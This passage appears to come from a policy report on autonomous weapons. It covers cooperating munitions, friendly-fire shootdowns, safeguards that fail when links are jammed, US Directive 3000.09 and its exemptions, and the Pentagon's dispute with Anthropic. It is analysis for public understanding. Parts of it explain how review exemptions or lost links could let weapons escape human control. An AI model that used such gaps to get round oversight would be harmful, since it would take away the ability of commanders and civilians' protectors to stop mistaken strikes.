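|---|---|
| One bomb takes over the target of another that the enemy shot down | Yes, and only the pairing has changed |
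| A spare bomb goes to an alternative target on the list | Yes, provided the staff checked the alternatives too |
| An operator sends the group a new target | Yes, during the flight |
| The group finds an unlisted lorry of the same type and attacks it | No, a person chose only the type |

AFRL says Golden Horde would allow only changes like the first three. The strongest argument for its position is that which bomb hits which target has little moral importance in itself. Twelve bombs and twelve targets can be paired in about 479 million ways, and no officer could examine them all. But if the bombs are identical and a person has judged each vehicle to be a lawful target, nobody is worse off because a vehicle is hit by bomb seven rather than bomb four. The software's choice is then much like choosing a route.

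Annett and Giordano (2025) point out in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that a system can perform one function autonomously without being autonomous as a whole. For example, a group of bombs may divide targets among themselves even though only people decide which targets are on the list.

The argument holds only if the commander's estimate of civilian harm covers the largest number of bombs that the group may send to one target, or the rules set a lower maximum. One bomb on a vehicle near a house may be acceptable where four would not be. In the last Golden Horde test, two bombs struck the same location.

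The other concerns how old the target information is when a bomb strikes. Staff tend to focus on the first choices, but a cooperating group may strike any of the alternatives, perhaps later than planned. If the information about an alternative is old, approving the list risks repeating the mistake at Minab. An expiry time for each entry would help, as would a rule sending any bomb with no valid entries left to a safe point.

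Critics doubt that the list will continue to govern what the weapons do. *Autonomous collaborative weapons*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, accepts that AFRL denied using AI to select or change targets in Golden Horde, but raises concerns about later development. Weapons in the Colosseum might adapt their plays in ways that operators did not expect, and it is unclear how much control people would keep if the aim is to let weapons change targets based on what their own sensors detect. The group adds that governments have not agreed on how much human control over target selection is necessary.

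Some descriptions of the later work support this concern. *Golden Horde*, by Johns Hopkins APL, which helped to run the competitions, describes the goal as weapons that "will learn from their environment". This may mean only that the weapons would learn to fly around defences, without changing the list of targets. In 2022 an American company won a $1.8 million Air Force contract for munitions that would assess the situation together, "vote" on a play and change it in flight. Its chief executive described algorithms with "'dialable' human influence", according to Defense Advancement's *USAF Awards Contract for Autonomous Swarming AI Munitions Development* (2022).

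AFRL's argument is stronger when the munitions carry a list of particular objects, because a person has selected every target and cooperation changes only which bomb strikes it and when. The critics are right when the list contains types of object, because the group then makes the selection that the directive reserves for an operator. When the target is a group, such as the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, it is hard to say whether the operator or the drones selected a particular tank. Cooperation makes that case more likely, since one drone that follows a straggling tank can call in the others.

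Commanders also have a reason to specify types of target instead of particular objects. Mobile targets soon leave their listed locations, and a group that can attack only listed targets may return, or fall on a fail-safe point, with most of its bombs unused. If human influence becomes a setting, a commander could make that change between missions without altering the bomb. The limits AFRL described for twelve bombs in 2020 and 2021 are therefore weak evidence of how the Air Force would use their successors.

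## Human approval when friendly forces are close

Suppose that, in the woodland example, a friendly patrol comes up the farm track instead of the farmer on the tractor. An officer watching the drone's video would call off the attack, and hardly any supporter of autonomous weapons would object. Work values a quick return to human control in air defence because it lets people prevent attacks on friendly forces. Deveraux assumes that weapons searching for ground targets will at first stay far from friendly troops.

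Limits set before launch protect friendly troops only if planners can predict where those troops will be. On 23 March 2003, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines in the Iraqi city of Nasiriyah. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004), investigators blamed poor communications links and a battle plan that changed during the fighting, and found that the pilots had acted properly on the information they had.

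Recognising friends is also difficult. Aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio signal, a system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't answer could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. On the ground, a camera may recognise a tank without showing whose it is.

Commanders also feel friendly fire more directly than most other mistakes. It kills people their own army sent into battle, and the survivors may hesitate to ask for support again.

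### What "danger close" means

"Danger close" is a warning in US fire support that friendly troops are near enough to the target to be at risk. An observer includes the words in the call for fire, the radio message that requests artillery. SimCT's *Danger Close*, a manual for a training simulator, follows the same procedure. The distance that counts as danger close depends on the weapon. Under US doctrine, an air strike is danger close if the weapon has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of incapacitating a friendly soldier at the troops' position.

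The attack can still go ahead after the warning, since troops may need a strike this close when the enemy is about to overrun them. The commander of those troops must accept the risk. In an air strike, a controller on the ground radios that commander's initials to the aircraft, and neither the controller nor the pilot can accept the risk on the commander's behalf.

Danger close covers the risk from blast and fragments when a weapon is aimed at a known place. A commander who gives initials is not confirming that the target is an enemy, and the risk calculation is reliable only if the positions used in it are accurate. A weapon that searches for its own target makes the calculation much harder, because nobody knows before launch where it will explode. The patrol's commander would have to accept the risk from a strike anywhere in the wood or keep the patrol well away from it.

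US forces already let a controller on the ground clear a pilot to make several attacks within limits such as an area or a type of target. This is their loosest type of control. Under the strictest, the controller must see both the aircraft and the target before each attack. The loosest type is close to what supporters of upstream control propose for machines, but it still lets the pilot look for friendly troops and the controller call off an attack.

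### Two aircraft that Patriot shot down

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air defence system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the US Army. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the job of shooting down ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars as Harpy does.

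In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent to an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery, according to the summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004). The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, received no reply and launched a missile, which killed both airmen instantly.

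The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, instead of those Iraq was known to have. The board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

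Equipment problems in both the aircraft and the battery made the mistake more likely. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without setting off a cockpit warning, so its crew didn't know they needed the procedures for flying without IFF. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry uses "autonomously" to mean that the battery was operating largely cut off from headquarters; people still launched the missile.

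American investigators blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules and was not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted those rules among the causes. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were "not sufficiently robust" to protect a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed. The British account is more useful because transponders will sometimes fail.

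Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before firing. Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his carrier.

The two main accounts of this second shootdown contradict each other. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that a battery had reported the jet as an Iraqi missile and that a command centre had then tracked it as one. A second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident in the identification, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

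In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. While searching for the missile, the interceptor's seeker detected White's jet instead.

Central Command therefore says that people approved an attack because they had a false picture of the situation, while Hawley says that nobody meant to approve one. Central Command had the investigators, but its summary doesn't explain how operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. Hawley's account does, though he published it 14 years later. The two accounts may partly describe the same event, since Hawley calls the order to make the launchers ready "tantamount to an order to engage". In his account, the human check failed because the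 officer giving the order didn't know, or had forgotten, what the system would do next.

The accounts also differ on blame. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. He considers that unfair hindsight.

Even a very reliable system could have made two such mistakes in this war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would cause two shootdowns on average. The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine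 missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this approval, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

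The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to the encrypted IFF system and safe return routes for aircraft. An Army briefing had already admitted that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised. He warns that even with somebody at the controls, Patriot is "a de facto fully automated system" if the crew is badly trained.

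### A cruiser that shot down its own side's jet

On the night of 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18s belonging to the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and both survived. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that people on the ships had themselves misunderstood the situation. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so the two returning jets appeared as "unknown". At least one was then misidentified as an anti-ship cruise missile. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking Navy ships with such missiles for months.

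Equipment had failed here too. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening, and IFF had been unreliable for weeks. The crew wrongly assumed that both were working. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. The officer responsible for overseeing the battle gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, despite a radio warning, "Stop shooting at us."

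The Navy's summary in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites poor cohesion, too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for sailors speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake. The Navy removed the cruiser's captain in January 2025.

People made the final decision to fire on the Tornado, and on the F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Patriot crew accepted the software's classification, a fairly clear case of automation bias, whereas the cruiser's crew misunderstood which aircraft were still in the air. A requirement for human approval would not have saved the F/A-18 in 2024, because the people giving it believed the jet was hostile.

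Friendly fire has continued in the war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es on 1 March 2026, and all six crew members survived, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). On 4 December, an American F-16 went down after another US aircraft targeted it by mistake, and its pilot ejected. Two days later, the Pentagon said it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The military has not said what part automation played in either incident.

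### Rules, doctrine and custom

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons does not require human approval for any attack, including those near friendly troops. It does require "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a passage quoted by the Mitchell Institute (2024), an American air power think tank, also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act "with appropriate care". Commanders might disagree about whether appropriate care near a friendly patrol means approving each strike.

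The Air Force's 2003 order to Patriot units comes much closer to such a rule. It required human approval to fire a weapon that could fire automatically, because of the danger to friendly aircraft. But it applied to only one weapon, and it concerned aircraft, not soldiers on the ground. Rules of engagement may contain other restrictions of this kind, but governments often keep them secret, so US forces may have such a rule even though the directive doesn't include one.

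Danger close is part of doctrine, which US commanders are expected to follow unless circumstances justify an exception. It requires a commander to accept the risk that any weapon poses to friendly troops, but it does not require the commander to confirm a target that software has selected.

Manufacturers can design a weapon to wait for approval, but what they say about their customers doesn't bind an army. Fortem's co-founder was only describing what his buyers wanted, and he did not mention friendly troops. Work and Deveraux describe good practice, which isn't legally binding either. People may stay in control near their own troops mostly by custom, which commanders under pressure can abandon without changing any written rules.

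After the president ordered a revision of the directive, Ruben Gallego, a US senator and Marine combat veteran, wrote to the defense secretary on 12 June 2026. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire against American troops involving autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons or software that recommends targets. He also asked whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might manipulate American weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians, in the hope that allies would then close their bases or airspace to US forces. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the existing directive.

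### A platoon leader's mistake in Afghanistan

An American officer's account of wounding soldiers on his own side has become an argument for keeping people in control. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khost in August 2009. Ramos was leading a platoon of Army Rangers that had been fighting for twenty hours, and intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking them and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported movement. His machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire.

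They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

He concludes that AI should inform such decisions but never make them. Software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, he writes, and autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he thinks they cannot replace people in close ground combat, because a machine can calculate probabilities but can't judge a scene such as a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

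The incident is poor evidence for this conclusion. An experienced leader with elite soldiers and good communications made the wrong decision. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, argues that critics of autonomous weapons rely on an idealised soldier who "perceives the world accurately" and "understands rationally". Ramos doesn't idealise himself, but his conclusion still requires human judgment to be better than a machine's in such a fight, which a case of failed human judgment can't establish.

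The incident doesn't show that a machine would have done better, either. The intercepts, the snipers and the machine gunners all pointed to the same conclusion, and software working from the same reports might well have reached it too. The crucial missing fact was apparently the other Rangers' position. A weapon that had this information could have been set not to fire there, with or without a person's approval.

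Ramos's account is more persuasive about what happens after the first shot. He learned of the mistake from a panicked radio call, which a drone without a communications link could not receive.

### Four safeguards when the links fail

Armies can protect the patrol in the woodland by tracking its position, marking a zone where the weapon must not strike, requiring approval for each attack, or letting a person abort an attack that has begun. All four depend to some extent on communications.

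| Safeguard | With working links | When jamming cuts the links |
|---|---|---|
| Position tracking | Shows where the patrol is | Shows where the patrol was, or nothing |
| No-strike zone | Keeps strikes away from the patrol, and staff can move the zone as the patrol moves | The weapon still obeys the stored zone if it knows its own position, but the patrol may have left it |
| Approval | A person can refuse the attack | The weapon receives no approval and holds its fire, so the target may escape |
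| Abort | A person can stop the attack | The weapon doesn't receive the order and attacks |

Failures in position tracking are the hardest to notice, because an old marker can look just like a current one. The Army sped up work on Blue Force Tracking after the 2003 invasion, according to Government Executive. But people may keep trusting a display after its data has stopped arriving, as the crew of the Gettysburg did. Showing the age of each position would reduce this danger.

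No-strike zones survive jamming better, since the weapon can store the boundary before launch. But they work only if the weapon calculates its own position correctly, and interference with satellite navigation can cause errors. The patrol also keeps moving. At a walking pace of 4 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within a kilometre of its last reported position after 15 minutes, an area of about 3 square kilometres. After half an hour, the area would be about 12.6 square kilometres. A zone that grew at this rate would protect the patrol, but it would soon cover the whole wood and prevent any attack there, including one on the launcher that is shelling the town.

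Approval and abort both let a person prevent a strike, but if the link fails, a weapon that needs approval does nothing, whereas one that a person can only abort goes ahead. Patriot's two modes differ in the same way. Approval is much safer for the patrol, provided that the designers have not programmed the weapon to treat a lost link as permission. However, requiring approval also means that jamming can stop the attack. Nor can approval protect the patrol if, like the tractor in the earlier example, it arrives after the link has failed during the final approach.

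Relying on identification signals can also make jamming more dangerous. Patriot's software treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. Under such a rule, jamming can make every friend within range look more hostile. Treating a missing reply as no evidence either way is safer for friendly forces, but more real enemies will get through.

Gallego credits the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons operate only within geographic limits and that people can terminate their use. Both safeguards are valuable, but the patrol in this example is already inside the permitted area, and an order to terminate can reach the weapon only over a working communications link. The patrol would be safer if the weapon also stored a no-strike zone and needed human approval to attack anywhere the patrol might have reached.

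### The patrol and the farmer

If the officer must approve the strike because a patrol might be on the track, the farmer seems to deserve no less protection. Armies have practical reasons for treating the patrol and the farmer differently. They know roughly where their own soldiers are and can tell when a strike would be close to them, but civilians do not report their positions. Civilians also live near many of the places where armies fight, so requiring approval wherever they might be would prevent autonomous attacks across much of the land. The ICRC accepts this consequence, since it would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians.

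One moral answer is that commanders owe special care to the soldiers they send into danger. That duty explains why a commander would protect the patrol, but it doesn't justify protecting the farmer less. The law of war does more to protect the farmer, because it limits the harm an attack may cause to civilians but places few limits on the risks an army takes with its own troops.

The danger-close procedure also suggests that strikes near civilians need human approval at least as much as strikes near friendly troops. Soldiers who ask for a strike close to their position may gain from it, and their own commander accepts the risk. A farmer near the target may gain nothing, and nobody on the radio can accept the risk for him. In planned strikes, US forces partly make up for this by sending attacks with higher expected civilian harm to more senior commanders, but this protects the farmer only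 if somebody expects him to be there.

Gallego asks about both groups in his letter, but he justifies protecting them mainly by American interests. The United States could lose its bases in a host country if civilians there are killed. This is a good reason to protect a farmer in Kuwait, but it doesn't apply to the children in Minab, whose government was at war with the United States.

The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) argues again for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would protect soldiers and civilians from a drone that targets them, but not the patrol or the farmer from a drone that attacks the launcher beside them. The patrol can at least report its position by radio. Nothing the army has stored in the drone will show that the farmer is on the track, so he depends even more than the patrol on somebody looking at a current picture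 before the attack.

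## What the United States requires before fielding an autonomous weapon

Most of the safeguards in US policy on autonomous weapons apply when officials decide whether a weapon should enter service. They are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The policy doesn't require anyone to check the area around a target before a drone attacks it.

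### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the government deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. In a 2018 white paper, it explained that the right level varies between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. Decisions made before the weapon acts can therefore meet the standard without a human in the loop.

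This standard is so flexible that an official who wanted to reject a weapon for allowing too little human judgment would have no definite rule to cite.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. A drone with permission to search the woodland for thirty minutes may not keep looking after that. However, the directive sets no maximum area or duration, so the commander decides how tight these limits are.

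Operators must also be able to understand the controls and see the weapon's status, and they must know how to switch its functions on and off. The directive does not require that a person be able to stop every attack. It puts weapons that people can stop in a separate category, "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

### Tests without a pass mark

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both go through realistic tests, including against an enemy that adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must look for unplanned behaviour, especially in munitions that cooperate. If a weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Later changes require more tests to make sure that the weapon's safety features haven't weakened.

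The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence", and its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The Pentagon could set a reliability threshold for each weapon in the surroundings it is meant for. A single threshold for all weapons would make little sense, because the same software can be far more reliable in one area than in another. Unless the Pentagon publishes its thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether it considers 300 trials without a mistake enough or requires 30,000.

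### Two reviews and four exemptions

Most autonomous weapons that attack without a human command also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must agree each time.

Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as missiles;
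- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by striking objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

All four exempt types of weapon still need tests and a legal review, and officials must document why a weapon is exempt. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons.

### One munition goes through the procedure

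Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition that uses a camera to search for truck-mounted rocket launchers. An operator approves each attack while the radio link works. If jamming cuts the link, the munition may attack any launcher it recognises inside a set area.

The munition counts as autonomous because of its second mode. None of the exemptions applies, because the munition is lethal and searches for targets instead of defending something. If the Army is unsure, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 version created and which consists of officials and military representatives.

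| Stage | Who must approve | What they would check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design limits the search and takes account of risks to other vehicles; test plans exist; lawyers have done a preliminary review |
| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The munition has passed realistic tests; operators understand it; developers can correct it quickly; lawyers have completed their review |

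The first review mostly covers designs and plans, while the second requires evidence. The Army can do a lot of work before either review, because formal development starts only after a preliminary design or, for a major programme, at a set point in the procurement process. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's head of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover the earlier science and technology phase, according to Breaking Defense. That phase can include field experiments.

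An approved munition needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Suppose the enemy paints stripes on its launchers and developers retrain the software to recognise them. Adding a few new pictures of the same launchers probably wouldn't require a review, but adding supply lorries to the target list almost certainly would. The directive gives little guidance on cases in between, and the working group advises only when asked.

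If war breaks out before the second review, any of the four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver on grounds of "urgent military need". The waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the Army would still have to test the munition and get a legal review, which the directive requires separately. But the senior officials would not have to check the results before soldiers received the weapon.

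### What is known of the review in practice

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet inferred that either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review or the Pentagon had granted waivers. When campaigners asked about the review's history in early 2023, the Pentagon said it could not comment on specific weapons.

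By March 2026, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The directive explains how to get a fully autonomous offensive weapon approved, so it doesn't support Just Security's reading that US forces currently authorise none. Just Security also notes that there are no reports to the contrary, but that is weak evidence because the Pentagon won't discuss particular weapons.

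Congress should know more than the public. The defense act for the 2024 budget year requires the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The following year's act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, adds the newest requirement: the secretary must notify the same committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. The law also covers any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon can't avoid the requirement by reissuing the policy under another number.

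The notice requirement prevents the Pentagon from keeping waivers of review secret from Congress, but it doesn't let Congress stop one. The notice can arrive a month after the waiver, when soldiers may already have used the weapon. The notice must be unclassified, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, and the secretary may put details in a classified annex. The law also doesn't require a notice when officials decide that a weapon is exempt from review, which is an easier way to avoid review than getting a waiver.

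### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and war. Its 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 fell on 3 September.

News and web searches on 6 December 2026 turned up no new directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without releasing it. If it has changed the directive, the defence committees should have received an explanation. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so even a published directive might not contain the whole policy.

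The memorandum gives only general instructions for the update. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and follow the memorandum's wider policy. That policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI. The memorandum doesn't mention the standard of appropriate human judgment or the senior reviews, so the Pentagon could keep both, shorten the reviews or drop them.

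The memorandum's definition of controllability could matter for weapons that attack without a communications link. A system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and correct it "as needed". A strict reading would rule out a drone that nobody can contact after launch, while a looser one would let developers examine the results between missions and correct the software then. The memorandum doesn't specify which reading applies, but the looser one fits its emphasis on speed much better.

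Senator Gallego, whose letter raised the risk of friendly fire, also asked whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. Other senators have tried to put limits into law. Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported committee approval of a set of rules in July. A statute would be harder to change than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

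### The dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum also deals with companies that limit how the military may use their AI. It doesn't name Anthropic, but Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, said in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) that there was "absolutely no question" that it came from the government's dispute with that company.

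Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These phrases come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept a similar term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

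On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude's use in Pentagon systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. The ruling did not decide whether the military should use fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling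 and was considering further review. No later ruling had come to light by early December.

The strongest argument for the Pentagon's terms is that elected leaders, not suppliers, answer for how the country fights. Soldiers also need to know that a tool will stay available during a war. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because US policy allows them and the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite. Anthropic would have had to rely on the review procedure described above. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who sign the first review, and he had turned down the exceptions that the company offered.

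Anthropic's prohibition might have kept Claude out of some weapons without preventing anyone from building them. The company could change its terms at any time, and the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors, as it soon started to do. The ban also appears not to have covered software that proposes targets for people to approve, which is closer to how the military used Claude in Iran.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year. Freedberg reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts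 foreign communications, was using a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, and that the exceptions would allow this use.

Freedberg takes the memorandum to mean that agencies must drop any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. The wording is a little narrower. A contract that forbids autonomous attacks does not by itself give the supplier a way to switch off the software, so a company with such a contract could argue that it complies with the memorandum. But given the memorandum's origin, officials will probably read it as Freedberg does.

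### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is also changing who buys and uses these weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with a four-star commander. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands direct forces in a region or for a function, while the armed services train and equip those forces. Hegseth wants this command to have some of the services' powers so that it can "fuse procurement with operations at scale", as quoted in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

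A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Owen West, on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead it. In a memo on 30 November, they set deadlines of 4 December for sending guidance to the forces and the end of the year for consulting Congress about the command's powers. The Pentagon is due to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027.

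That date may depend on Congress, which has to authorise a new combatant command. If Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo quoted in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon could then do some of the work without the full command.

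The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, which could include remotely piloted drones. That is broader than its name, which suggests weapons that choose their own targets. Nothing in the published plans exempts the command from Directive 3000.09.

The update should still address how the rules would apply if the command both developed and used weapons. Under the 2023 directive, the armed services and defence agencies develop weapons and submit them for review, and combatant commanders must use them as approved. Special Operations Command already does both. A second command that did so would learn from combat faster, which is Hegseth's aim. But it would also judge whether its own software changes were large enough to need a new review, while under pressure to get them to the front.

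### Too slow, or too easy to avoid

NSPM-11 says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force similarly promised not to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument is that an enemy can change its camouflage or jamming within weeks, while each senior review needs three busy officials to agree and the directive gives them no deadline. If every major software change needed two more reviews, the munition could be out of date before it reached soldiers.

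However, there is no public example of a weapon the review delayed. If no weapon had to go through the review before 2019, it can't have delayed any before then, although a confusing procedure may have discouraged people from proposing one. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that the 2012 version didn't explain whom to ask or how to begin. The 2023 version added a flow chart and the working group, and Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association expected these changes to make approval easier. The counter-drone complaint is also a poor argument against the senior review, because most supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against drones are exempt from it.

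Critics think the exemptions are too wide. Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that in the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles, "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". His example is a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If the robot wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval for the cannon, because crewed tanks still count as objects. By the same reasoning, the Army could present its loitering munition as an escort for uncrewed supply trucks.

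The directive partly addresses this. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, so an escort munition could not be sent to hunt for launchers in the woodland without it. The exemption also requires a supervisor who can stop the attack. But someone still has to decide what counts as defence, and the people who want to use the weapon will probably be the first to do so.

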